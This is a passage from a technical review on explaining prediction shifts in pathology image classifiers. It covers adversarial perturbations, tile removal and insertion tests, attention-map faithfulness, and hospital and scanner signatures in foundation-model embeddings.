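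Tissue has strong correlations of this kind, such as between lymphocytes and mucin in unstable bowel tumours, so different pathology models could plausibly have similar arrangements. But the universal pattern fits this explanation poorly, because it damaged Virchow2 more than Prov-GigaPath, even though Prov-GigaPath appears to resemble UNI2-h more closely. Shared non-robust features could explain this if Virchow2 shares more of them with UNI2-h, but nobody has measured that.

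### What a decoded perturbation would contain

The theories make different predictions about which features an attack changes. An experimenter could check these predictions by comparing the embeddings of the original and attacked tiles, for instance with a sparse autoencoder.

| Source of the vulnerability | Features that should change | How to check on unaltered tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features | Faint patterns that normally accompany the new class | The same features predict the label |
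| Superposition | Many features, mostly unrelated to the diagnosis, each changed slightly | Their directions overlap with the class direction, but most do not predict the label |
| A quirk of one network | A pattern specific to that network | The pattern does not help a new network to classify |

In an attack that hides a breast tumour, non-robust features might appear as a slight shift towards a nuclear texture more common in normal ducts. Superposition might produce small increases in fat, mucin, red blood cells and pen marks, none of which is a reason to call the tile normal. One attack could involve both. The autoencoder could also split or merge features, so a real list of changed features would be harder to interpret than these examples.

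Both theories explain why a pathologist would see no change. A non-robust feature is too faint or too fine to notice, and the visible cells stay the same. With superposition, the feature might be one a pathologist knows well, such as mucin, but the attack activates the network's mucin direction without putting any mucin in the tile. The blinded reading by Foote and colleagues is compatible with both theories, so it can't show which is correct.

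Researchers usually name a feature by looking at ordinary tiles that activate it strongly, so the name may not describe a tile that has been attacked. Even if "mucin" is an accurate name for a feature, an attack may raise that feature on a tile that contains no mucin. The experimenter should therefore report that the model's mucin feature rose, and check separately whether the image contains any mucin.

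The theories also differ on how much an explanation can achieve. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Under the superposition theory, such an explanation may be possible, because the overlapping features could each be understandable if a good enough tool separated them. It is still unknown which theory applies to an ordinary pathology classifier.

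### Larger changes that people can recognise

Adversarial training changes the model, rather than seeking a better tool to explain it. If small perturbations no longer change the prediction, an attacker has to make larger ones, and these may have to resemble the new class.

The example with nucleus size and texture shows how this could happen. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, in their setting, adversarial training leaves the learned class averages alone but inflates the learned variances. For independent measurements, each variance v becomes

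v/2 + c + √(cv + v²/4),

where c grows with the strength of the attack. With c = 0.1, the variance of size rises from 1 to 1.19, and that of texture from 0.0025 to 0.117. The table gives the new weights and the smallest change, by straight-line distance, that brings a typical tumour tile to the decision boundary.

| Training | Weight on size | Weight on texture | Change in size | Change in texture |
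|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 40 | −0.003 | −0.125 |
| Adversarial | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.54 | −0.55 |

An attack on the ordinary classifier changes almost only the invisible texture. After adversarial training, the total change needed to alter the prediction is about six times as large. It includes shrinking the nuclei by more than a quarter of the size difference between tumour and normal nuclei, which a pathologist might notice. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered tiles from about 99% to 86%.

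Experiments on photographs are consistent with this explanation. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe how changing an image to raise an ordinary network's score for another class usually produces a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, the same procedure produces an image that looks strikingly like the new class. They also found this resemblance with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

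The recognisable changes are often much larger than those in a typical attack. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that its examples allow far larger perturbations than the training did. According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), there was not yet a numerical measure of whether changes were recognisable, so people judged this by looking at the pictures. A model doesn't need to be very robust to produce recognisable changes. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports recognisable features after weak adversarial training, which gave little protection but kept accuracy close to normal. That could suit pathology, where a large loss of accuracy would be hard to accept.

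In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, six radiologists rated saliency maps for X-rays, CT and MRI, and found those from adversarially trained models significantly more interpretable. Their ratings measure how plausible the maps look to experts, not whether the maps are faithful. The study's images also did not include tissue slides.

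*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), the closest test on histology, used perturbations to teach people. The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on photographs and then on colon tissue labelled as benign or precancerous. They altered training images to raise the model's score for the correct class and showed them to beginners, starting with easy images and strong alterations and gradually reducing the help. They then tested the beginners on unaltered images. Across tissue, skin lesions and moths, the beginners' accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than that of people who trained on ordinary images.

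This suggests that the perturbations emphasised something people could learn to see, but the study also chose its images carefully, so the gain cannot be attributed to the perturbations alone. The perturbations strengthened the prediction of the correct class instead of reversing it, and the learners were not pathologists. There seems to be no published test of whether pathologists can recognise the changes that flip an adversarially trained tissue classifier's predictions.

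Such a test could use the two kidney ResNets, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially. For each network, an experimenter would find the smallest changes that turn clear cell predictions into papillary ones, then ask blinded pathologists to name the subtype in the altered tiles. If they answered "papillary" only for tiles altered using the adversarially trained network, pathologists could read its perturbations as tissue changes. The comparison should include random noise of the same size, since large changes might make the tiles harder to read.

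Even a positive result would explain only the adversarially trained network. The ordinary one may rely on different features, so its changed prediction would remain unexplained. A recognisable change can also be irrelevant to the diagnosis. If one hospital's slides are pinker and most of its patients have tumours, a classifier may learn to associate pink with tumour. Reversing that prediction could require a large and obvious change in colour, so adversarial training would probably not remove the association.

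## Removing and inserting tissue to test what a slide classifier uses

Adversarial noise changes so many pixels that it is hard to tell which tissue a prediction depends on. A more direct experiment is to remove real tissue from a slide, or insert some, and measure how the output changes. This is easy with multiple-instance models because they pool a set of tile embeddings, and an experimenter can add or remove embeddings without altering any pixels. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called HIPPO that works this way.

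### Editing a slide's set of tiles

To remove a tile, the experimenter deletes its embedding from the set. To insert one, she adds an embedding computed from another slide. If F(X) is the model's output for the full set of tiles X, the effect of a group of tiles R is

F(X) − F(X without R).

Removal tests whether the tissue is necessary for the prediction, and insertion tests whether it is sufficient. The encoder processes only intact tiles, so its output can't be affected by a black square or visible seam. The model must accept any number of tiles and ignore their positions, as ordinary attention-pooling models do.

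The experimenter can choose the tiles from a pathologist's outlines, from the attention weights, or by a search. The search removes each tile in turn, measures the effect, and puts the tile back. After testing every tile, it permanently discards the one with the largest effect, then repeats the process with the remaining tiles. On a slide with 10,000 tiles, the first round alone takes 10,000 runs of the pooling network, so the group sometimes removed tiles in batches.

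### Missed tumours and misleading normal tissue

The main experiments used CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides on which pathologists outlined breast cancer metastases. The test set has 80 slides without metastases and 49 with them, 27 of which contain only micrometastases (deposits no more than 2 mm across). The group trained attention-pooling classifiers on six encoders. The classifier that used UNI, a pathology foundation model, had a balanced accuracy of 1.00 on the unedited slides.

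Removing every tumour tile should turn all 49 positive slides negative. The UNI classifier labelled only 73% of the edited slides negative, the lowest figure of the six, while Phikon, RetCCL, CTransPath and Virchow2 scored between 86% and 92%. On the slides that had held larger metastases, UNI scored 59% and the sixth encoder, REMEDIS, scored 77%. Also removing the tissue within 1,024 micrometres of the tumour raised UNI's figure for all 49 slides from 73% to 88%. UNI had evidently been using tissue around the tumour as well as the tumour itself.

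That surrounding tissue alone could also produce a positive prediction. The group cut a ring 1,024 micrometres wide from around each tumour and added its tiles to the normal slides. On average across those slides, 10 of the 49 rings triggered a positive prediction from the UNI classifier, and 5 from the one using another encoder, Phikon. The group concludes that the models had learned to associate tumour-free tissue with metastasis. This conclusion assumes that the tumour outlines are complete, since a few overlooked tumour cells would have the same effect. Rings that began 256 micrometres outside the outline still triggered positives in 7 cases with UNI and 5 with Phikon, which makes overlooked cells a less likely explanation.

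Some classifiers had trouble with small tumours. The group inserted one tumour tile, 128 micrometres across, into each of the 80 normal slides. The UNI classifier missed it in 33 slides, CTransPath in 28 and Virchow2 in 24, while the other three never missed it. But the group used the same tile in all 80 slides, so this is weak evidence of how the encoders rank on small tumours in general. RetCCL detected the tile in every slide, yet it did worst when the group inserted each of the 49 complete tumours into each normal slide, detecting 63% of the 3,920 combinations, against 98% for UNI.

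The group also searched for the largest tumour that a classifier would miss by repeatedly adding the tumour tile that left the predicted probability lowest. In some cases they could add 1.5 square millimetres of tumour, about 92 tiles, without a positive prediction. A round deposit of that area would be 1.4 mm across. This is a worst case, because the search selected the tiles that did least to raise the predicted probability. With randomly chosen tumour tiles, most models' sensitivity levelled off after about 16 tiles.

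The CTransPath classifier missed a metastasis on a slide where its attention lay mostly on fat, and removing the fat tiles corrected the prediction. Adding the same fat to the other 48 positive slides made the CTransPath classifier miss only one more metastasis, and the most for any encoder was five. The fat therefore explains the error on the original slide fairly well, but it doesn't reliably cause classifiers to miss metastases on other slides.

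### Why a high attention weight may not matter

In the fat case, the attention map pointed to the right tissue. The arithmetic of attention pooling shows why it often won't. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, set out the standard formulas. The model computes a positive weight aⱼ for each tile j, with all weights summing to 1, and averages the tile embeddings zⱼ using these weights. If the last layer is linear, with weights w and constant b, the slide's logit is

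F = Σⱼ aⱼ sⱼ, where sⱼ = w·zⱼ + b.

Here sⱼ is the tile's own score, the logit that the model would give a slide containing only that tile. Removing tile k divides its weight among the remaining tiles in proportion to their weights. The logit then changes from F to

(F − aₖsₖ) / (1 − aₖ).

Removing a tile whose own score equals the slide's logit does not change that logit, however large the tile's weight. The table shows an invented slide with three tiles and a tumour logit of 0.6.

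| Tile | Attention weight | Own score | Logit after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroma | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Tumour | 0.1 | 12 | −0.67 | −1.27 |
| Fat | 0.3 | −3 | 2.14 | +1.54 |

An attention map would show the stroma tile as the brightest, but removing that tile barely changes the logit. The tumour tile has the lowest attention weight, yet removing it flips the prediction. The fat tile has the largest effect and lowers the logit, which the map can't show.

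Kaczmarzyk and colleagues planted a false clue by adding 36 copies of a blue tile, imitating a pathologist's pen mark, to every normal slide and training a new classifier. It reached a balanced accuracy of 1.0, and its attention map highlighted the metastases, but removing all the tumour tiles didn't change its predictions. The useful clue on a positive slide was the absence of blue tiles, which an attention map cannot show because it covers only the tiles present. Inserting the blue tiles into positive slides would test this directly.

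A pathologist looking at that attention map would have been reassured for no good reason. An accurate model can also have an attention map that looks wrong. Chraki and colleagues tested a transformer-based slide model that detected metastases with an AUROC of 0.999, but its attention scored only 28 out of 100 for agreement with the tumour outlines, compared with 93 for ordinary attention pooling. How closely attention matches the outlines is therefore poor evidence of what a model uses.

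Tissue with high attention can also count against the model's prediction. In experiments with survival models, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed the 1% of tiles with the highest attention from slides that the model considered high-risk. These tiles had been lowering the predicted risk in 30 of 67 melanomas and 102 of 256 breast cancers. The tiles found by HIPPO's search always raised the predicted risk, but that comparison is less informative because the search selects tiles for that effect.

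The same applies to their results for IDH, a gene whose mutations help to classify brain tumours. Among 38 slides on which the model had missed a mutation, removing the 20% of tiles with the highest attention corrected the prediction for 16%, while removing the 20% found by the search corrected it for 76%. However, deleting the tiles whose removal most increases the mutation score is a kind of attack. The group could run the same search on slides without the mutation and count how many the model then classifies as mutant. If the share were similar, the 76% would mostly measure how easily removing tiles changes the model's output.

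Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, later used attention to form hypotheses about which tissue mattered and removed tissue to test them. Using HIPPO, they found that tumour regions were both necessary and sufficient for high-risk predictions.

### Real tumour tissue and optimised patches

Inserting a tumour tile makes a visible change that alters the correct label. An attacker can also make a visible change that leaves the correct label alone. Kumar, Sharma and Narayan (2024), in *Attacking CNNs in Histopathology with SNAP*, scattered small patches shaped like cells over images of lymph node tissue. If m is a mask with the value 1 inside the patches and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

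x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Unlike the noise in the earlier attacks, δ replaces the pixels inside the patches instead of adding a little to them. The group optimised all the patches together to make the classifier report no metastasis, and kept their colours within the range of the tissue so that they would blend in.

Accuracy fell from 96.28% to 69.0%. The 96.28% was measured on the model's training images; its accuracy on validation images was 89.35% before any attack. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many tumours the model missed, because an attack towards "no metastasis" doesn't lower accuracy on images without tumour. If half the images contained tumour and the model classified all the others correctly, 69% accuracy would mean that it missed 62% of the tumour images.

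An image counts as positive if its central region contains even one pixel of tumour, so a patch in the centre could cover the only evidence. Plain pink patches of the same shape in the same places would be a good control. If they did not change the prediction, the optimised pattern would be responsible for the change seen with the original patches. The group did not report this control, or ask pathologists whether they noticed the patches.

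| Visible edit | Possible effect on the prediction | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real tumour tiles added to a normal slide | Negative to positive | Meaningful, if the tumour cells cause it |
| Optimised patches added to a tumour image | Positive to negative | Spurious, if the tumour remains visible |
| Fat added to a slide with a metastasis | Positive to negative | Spurious |
| Tissue from around a tumour added to a normal slide | Negative to positive | Spurious for the presence of tumour, though the tissue may be a real clue to a tumour nearby |

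All four edits are large enough to see, so visibility doesn't determine whether a shift is meaningful. Even the tumour insertion needs a control, because the tiles also carry the donor slide's stain and scanner traces. Adding the same number of tumour-free tiles from the donor would show how much of the shift those traces cause. The rings of surrounding tissue are similar to this control, and they were sometimes enough to trigger a positive prediction.

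### Deletion tests for heat maps

Removing tiles can also test how faithful a heat map is. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the highest-ranked tiles first and tracks the output. If the map is faithful, the score for the predicted class should fall quickly. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) removed tiles in 100 steps, repeated this from the lowest-ranked tiles up, and measured faithfulness by the area between the two curves. It compared six heat-map methods and a random ranking across 60 combinations of dataset, encoder and pooling model.

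Attention maps were often hardly better than random. The simplest method, running the model on each tile alone and using the output as that tile's score, did best overall, with an average rank of 1.8 out of 7. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, was close behind at 2.1. For attention pooling with a linear last layer, running a tile alone gives exactly the sⱼ in the formula above. In a transformer, tiles affect one another before pooling, so a tile may affect the output differently when run alone, and relevance propagation did better there.

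A deletion test on an ordinary image has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the replacement may itself affect the model's output. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that slide models avoid this problem because they can take any number of tiles. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model may accept 50 tiles of pure fat even if no slide in its training data looked like that. The group also had to give the model an array of zeros after the last step. The score weights every step equally, so about half of it comes from slides that have lost more than half their tiles.

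In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They replaced the deleted regions with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity, or used attention masking, which excludes the regions from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the confidence curve (lower is better) for a random order and three of the saliency methods. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

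| Replacement | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The order of the top two methods depends on the replacement, as the paper reports, but the differences between them are well within the margins of error. The replacement has a larger effect on the comparison with random order, where HiResCAM is clearly better under attention masking but slightly worse under black replacement. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, so replacing almost any region with it probably disrupted the model. The study covers one task, on which the model was only 57% accurate, so its ranking of the methods may not carry over to pathology. The problem with replacements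 probably does carry over, since Innani and colleagues warn that covering tissue with a solid colour creates artefacts that distort the result.

Chraki and colleagues changed the model's training to make attention more faithful. Their CAR-MIL model learns a second set of attention weights, which must stay close to the first but lead to a different prediction. They ranked the tiles by the difference between the two sets. As they removed tiles in this order, the model's confidence fell smoothly. When they used an ordinary model and removed tiles by attention weight, its confidence rose at some points. The formula above predicts such rises, because a heavily weighted tile can push the logit either way. But the comparison changed both the model and the ranking method, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

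They also tested CAR-MIL on sets of handwritten digits, where the correct evidence for and against each label is known. On two tasks, it scored 84.6 and 89.7 for identifying both kinds of evidence, compared with 61.5 and 53.1 for ordinary attention. Running the ordinary model on one digit at a time gave scores of 78.5 and 87.7, so most of the improvement did not require retraining.

### Limits of tile-level edits

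Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge that their edited slides may not be biologically plausible. A lymph node slide with the metastasis removed still contains the tissue that the metastasis disturbed, and a slide made only of tumour would be very unusual. A surprising prediction on such a slide may show only how the model handles unfamiliar input.

Removing one tile at a time can also hide the importance of a group. If a slide's weight is spread over many similar tumour tiles, each tile's own score is close to the slide's logit, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though removing them all could flip the prediction. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Symb-xMIL*, that heat maps do not explain how a model combines evidence from different regions.

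Even when a group of tiles clearly affects the prediction, the experiment doesn't show which property of the tiles is responsible. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added lymphocyte-rich tiles from low-risk melanomas to high-risk ones, and the average predicted risk fell from 0.60 to 0.25. By their definition, each of these tiles also contained more than five tumour cells, and the tiles came from a different patient than the slide they were added to. When they instead copied a high-risk slide's own lymphocyte-rich tiles a hundred times, the risk fell by only 21%. This fall may have been smaller because some slides had few such tiles to copy, but the donor's tumour cells or stain could also have caused part of the larger fall.

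Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a model that predicts papillomavirus infection from head and neck tumours. In one group of infected tumours, the most relevant tiles contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every tumour in the group came from the tonsil. The model may have detected the tonsil, where these infections are common, rather than a reaction to the virus.

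Noise spread over every tile is harder still to explain this way, because removing some tiles leaves the noise in all the others. An experimenter with both the original and attacked versions of a slide could replace attacked tiles with their originals, a few at a time, and see when the prediction recovers. For the attack by Liu and colleagues, which altered a single tile, this would quickly find that tile. For the universal pattern, it could show which tiles affect the slide's prediction most, but not whether the noise acted through false nuclei, colour or fine texture.

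## Hospital and scanner signatures as a source of spurious predictions

The stain and scanner traces on a donor slide's tiles are called a centre signature. A classifier may learn such signatures in training, so they can also cause wrong predictions on unaltered slides. They are useful for explaining prediction shifts because slides are usually labelled by hospital and scanner, which lets an experimenter measure whether a changed image has moved closer to another hospital's signature.

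### How a hospital becomes evidence for a diagnosis

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) traces the signature to every stage of preparation. Some laboratories freeze tissue and others fix it in formalin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. Colours depend on the stain's recipe and exposure time. Scanners differ in calibration, resolution and compression. Hospitals also treat different patients, so part of the signature reflects real biological differences.

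The group took slides of six cancer types from more than 3,000 patients in the public TCGA collection and trained networks to name the hospital that had submitted each slide. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across cancer types. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the networks' performance. The AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type after stain normalisation, which adjusts all slides to similar colours.

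A network can learn the signature without being trained on hospital labels. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks with the same structure on TCGA slides from more than 140 hospitals. Features from DenseNet, trained on images of everyday objects, identified the hospital with 70% accuracy. Features from KimiaNet, trained to classify cancer types in TCGA, did so with more than 86% accuracy.

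A classifier can use the hospital signature to predict a label that is more common at one hospital than another. Suppose hospital A contributes 80 tumour slides and 20 normal ones, and hospital B contributes 20 tumour slides and 80 normal ones. A model that recognised only the hospital would be right 80% of the time. If the signature and the tissue evidence are independent within each class, the most accurate classifier adds ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 to the tumour logit for slides from A and subtracts 1.39 for slides from B. A tile whose tissue alone gives a logit of 1 then has a tumour probability of 92% at A and 40% at B. Replacing A's signature with B's without changing the tissue would lower the tile's logit by 2.77 and change the prediction from tumour to normal.

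BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

Howard and colleagues estimated how much these shortcuts inflate reported accuracy. They trained models to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic characteristics, first with the usual split, in which each hospital's slides appear in both the training and test sets, and then with each hospital's slides in only one set. AUROC fell by 0.069 on average and by 0.291 in the worst case. Of the 56 characteristics that the models could predict with the usual split, 20 were no longer significantly detectable. Losing the shortcuts does not explain the whole drop, because slides from an unfamiliar hospital are also harder for a model that never learned a shortcut.

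### Two versions of the robustness index

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured whether cancer type or hospital has more influence on a foundation model's embeddings. They used 2,000 TCGA tiles covering five cancer types and five centres. For every tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar embeddings and calculated

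robustness index = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same centre,

with both counts added up over all tiles. A value above 1 means that the class has more influence. Of the ten models they tested, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Random embeddings would also score about 1 here, because the classes and centres in this dataset have the same mix of sizes. A score near 1 therefore means only that the two influences are about equal.

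The group also traced the errors of a simple classifier that gives each tile the most common class among its nearest neighbours. On breast and colon tiles, which came from all five centres, about a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong class would be expected to come from the tile's own centre by chance. The actual share was higher for all ten models. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours came from the same centre. This explanation is faithful because the classifier uses only the neighbours' votes, but it applies only to classifiers of this type.

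Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, then built PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all 20 models they tested. Their robustness index has a different formula, which Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, write as

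RI = SO / (SO + OS).

SO counts neighbours of the same class from other centres, and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. The formula ignores neighbours that match the tile in both respects or in neither, since they don't show whether class or centre has the stronger influence. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the two influences are equal at 0.5.

The table applies both formulas to two invented tumour tiles from hospital A, each with ten neighbours and each treated as a whole dataset.

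| | First tile | Second tile |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 4 | 7 |
| Tumour, other hospitals | 3 | 2 |
| Normal, hospital A | 2 | 1 |
| Normal, other hospitals | 1 | 0 |
| Original index | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 | 9/8 ≈ 1.13 |
| PathoROB index | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |

The first tile scores higher on the original index but lower on PathoROB's. However, the same influence is always stronger under both formulas, because the original index exceeds 1 exactly when PathoROB's exceeds 0.5.

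*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the 20 models' PathoROB scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores aren't directly comparable with Virchow2's 1.2, because the break-even point is 0.5 on PathoROB and 1 on the earlier scale. The best PathoROB score is therefore well above break-even. UNI2-h is below break-even in the earlier study but averages 0.757 on PathoROB. The change of formula can't explain this difference, so it must come from the choice of tiles and the number of neighbours.

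Averages also hide large differences between datasets. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Phikon-v2 scores 0.77 on oesophageal tissue but 0.02 on lymph nodes from Camelyon, a collection from five Dutch centres. Yet Grisi and colleagues found that its nearest neighbours on Camelyon separate tumour from normal tissue with 95% accuracy. Both results are possible because the index excludes neighbours that match a tile in both class and centre, as most do on Camelyon. Only 10% to 46% of Camelyon tiles, depending on the model, had any neighbour that counted. A model with a low score can therefore recognise tumours very well, even though it places tiles closer to others from the same hospital than to others of the same class when the two conflict.

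The index predicts how easily a classifier learns the shortcut. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on sets of tiles in which the hospital was increasingly correlated with the label. Models with a higher index kept more of their accuracy on familiar hospitals, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.92 across three datasets.

To study individual tiles, they proposed the margin

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

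where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other centres, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of other classes from the same centre. A negative margin means that the hospital has more influence on that tile's position. On Camelyon, 13% of tiles had a zero or negative margin even in Virchow2, which did best by median margin, and 37% did in UNI2-h. A model's overall score is therefore a weak guide to whether the hospital could explain one particular prediction.

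### Fine-tuning against stain and scanner differences

Developers can try to remove the signature by training the encoder further. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) did this with a public set of tissue samples stained with 13 versions of H&E and imaged on seven scanners. In each exercise, the network received one tile and had to find the same spot of tissue among 900 tiles that all shared a different combination of stain and scanner. Because every candidate had the same signature, only the tissue could identify the match. The training adjusted small sets of added weights that made up less than 5% of each model's parameters.

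The average PathoROB index rose for all seven models. It rose least for Virchow2, by 0.048 to 0.909, and most for Phikon-v2, by 0.366 to 0.836. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the group also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep.

Other results were mixed. On 38 slide-level tasks from a separate cancer collection, average AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the model. But on a 32-class test built from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 percentage points in those 20. For four of the seven models, predicted probabilities also matched actual frequencies less well.

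The drop in performance on TCGA may mean that the model stopped relying on site signatures. Each submitting-site code in TCGA belongs to a single cancer type, so a model can use the signature to predict the cancer type and should score lower when it stops doing so. The training may also have removed useful information about the tissue, and the paper does not rule out either explanation. Repeating the test with no hospital in both the training and test sets, as Howard and colleagues did, would help to distinguish them. If the drop disappeared, reliance on site signatures would be the more likely explanation.

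*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and reports no trade-off with performance. However, the preprint doesn't describe the training method, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out, so other groups can't check or repeat the work. The preprint does show that, before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's embeddings from three Camelyon centres with the same scanner model formed one cloud, while those from each of the two centres with other scanners formed a separate cloud. Much of the apparent hospital signature in this dataset may therefore be a scanner signature.

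### Removing scanner features from an embedding

An approach that needs less compute leaves the encoder unchanged and edits its embeddings. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder that represents each embedding as 3,840 features. They had images of the same prostate samples from two scanners, A and B, and trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from these features. They then set the features that most strongly indicated scanner B to zero and trained a second classifier on images from scanner A to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

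The table gives the AUROC for relapse, in percent. The four unseen preparations include thinner and thicker sections.

| Images | Original embedding | Autoencoder, no masking | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners A and B | 68.39 | 69.32 | 69.57 | 69.18 |
| Four unseen preparations | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |
| Thin sections alone | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |

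On the familiar scanners, most of the gain came from the autoencoder rather than the masking. On the unseen preparations, the best version gained 0.74 points on average but lost 1.85 points on thin sections. That version masked 3,500 of the 3,840 features, and many of those must carry little information about the scanner, so the improvement might come partly from using a simpler classifier. Masking 3,500 features at random and predicting relapse again would test this.

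Witte and colleagues found that features linked to the scanner often responded to the same tissue regions on both scanners, though some also responded to the background. Such a feature may represent real tissue even though its strength varies with the scanner, in which case masking it also removes information about the tissue. They measured robustness with a third index, which subtracts the influence of the scanner from that of the label. With two classes and two hospitals, this index would give 0.2 for both tiles in the ten-neighbour example, so its values are not comparable with those of the other two indices. It rose as they masked more scanner features and changed little when they masked up to several hundred features at random.

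In a smaller test, Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, trained an added layer to help one classifier identify the type of breast cancer while making a second classifier fail to identify the hospital. With UNI2-h, accuracy on cancer type stayed at 92%, while the AUROC for the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51. This suggests that information about cancer type can be at least partly separated from information about the hospital. But the test used only 80 slides from four hospitals, and accuracy in naming the hospital fell to 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common hospitals. The layer may have learned to defeat the second classifier without removing all of the hospital signature. A stricter test would train a new classifier to identify the hospital from the cleaned embeddings.

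### Testing whether a shift follows the hospital

The same labelled tiles can help to explain a prediction shift. The experimenter first finds the average embedding of tumour tiles at hospital A and at hospital B. The difference between them, u, is the centre direction. The difference between tumour and normal tiles from the same hospital, v, is the tissue direction. If the changed image moves the embedding by Δ, she finds the numbers α and β that best fit

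Δ = αu + βv + r,

where r is the movement that neither direction explains. An α of 1 means that the tile has moved the full average distance from A to B. If the last layer is linear with weights w, the change in the logit divides in the same way:

w·Δ = α(w·u) + β(w·v) + w·r.

In an invented example with a three-number embedding, let u = (4, 0, 0), v = (0, −2, 0) and w = (−1, 2, 3). The classifier has learned to treat hospital B as evidence against tumour, because w·u = −4. Perturbing a tumour tile moves its embedding by (3, −0.4, −0.5).

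| Movement | Amount | Effect on tumour logit |
|---|---|---|
| Towards hospital B | α = 0.75 | −3.0 |
| Towards normal tissue | β = 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Neither | r = (0, 0, −0.5) | −1.5 |
| Total | | −5.3 |

More than half of the shift comes from the movement towards hospital B. The unexplained movement is only a sixth as long but causes over a quarter of the shift, so comparing distances alone would be misleading.

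How to interpret these numbers depends on what changed in the image. If the change was adversarial noise, the whole shift is spurious, including the −0.8 towards normal tissue, and the test shows only what kind of mistake the model made. If an editing tool removed some tumour cells, the −0.8 could be meaningful, while the −3.0 would suggest that the tool had also altered the stain or some other part of the signature.

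The centre direction can include real differences between the hospitals' patients. Images of the same tissue from two scanners, like those in *EXPOSE*, avoid this problem, though they cover only the scanner's part of the signature. The experimenter can also use them to check the method, since replacing one scanner's image with the other's should give an α near 1 and a β near 0. Random noise of the same size as the attack should give small values for both. The experimenter should calculate the directions from other patients' tiles, separately for each tissue type, because a scanner may affect fat and tumour differently.

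The fine-tuning studies offer indirect evidence about adversarial perturbations. Their benchmark measures how much an attack lowers a model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, this drop was smaller after fine-tuning for all seven models on 9 of 16 datasets. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, the average drop shrank for all ten models, including from 31.1 to 7.7 points for Virchow2.

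These results are consistent with attacks partly exploiting centre signatures, but the training may simply have made the models less sensitive to small pixel changes in general. The benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure how much performance fell, not which way the embeddings moved. Measuring α for the same attacks before and after fine-tuning would test this directly. If attacks exploit the signature, α should be well above its value for random noise before fine-tuning and closer to that value afterwards.

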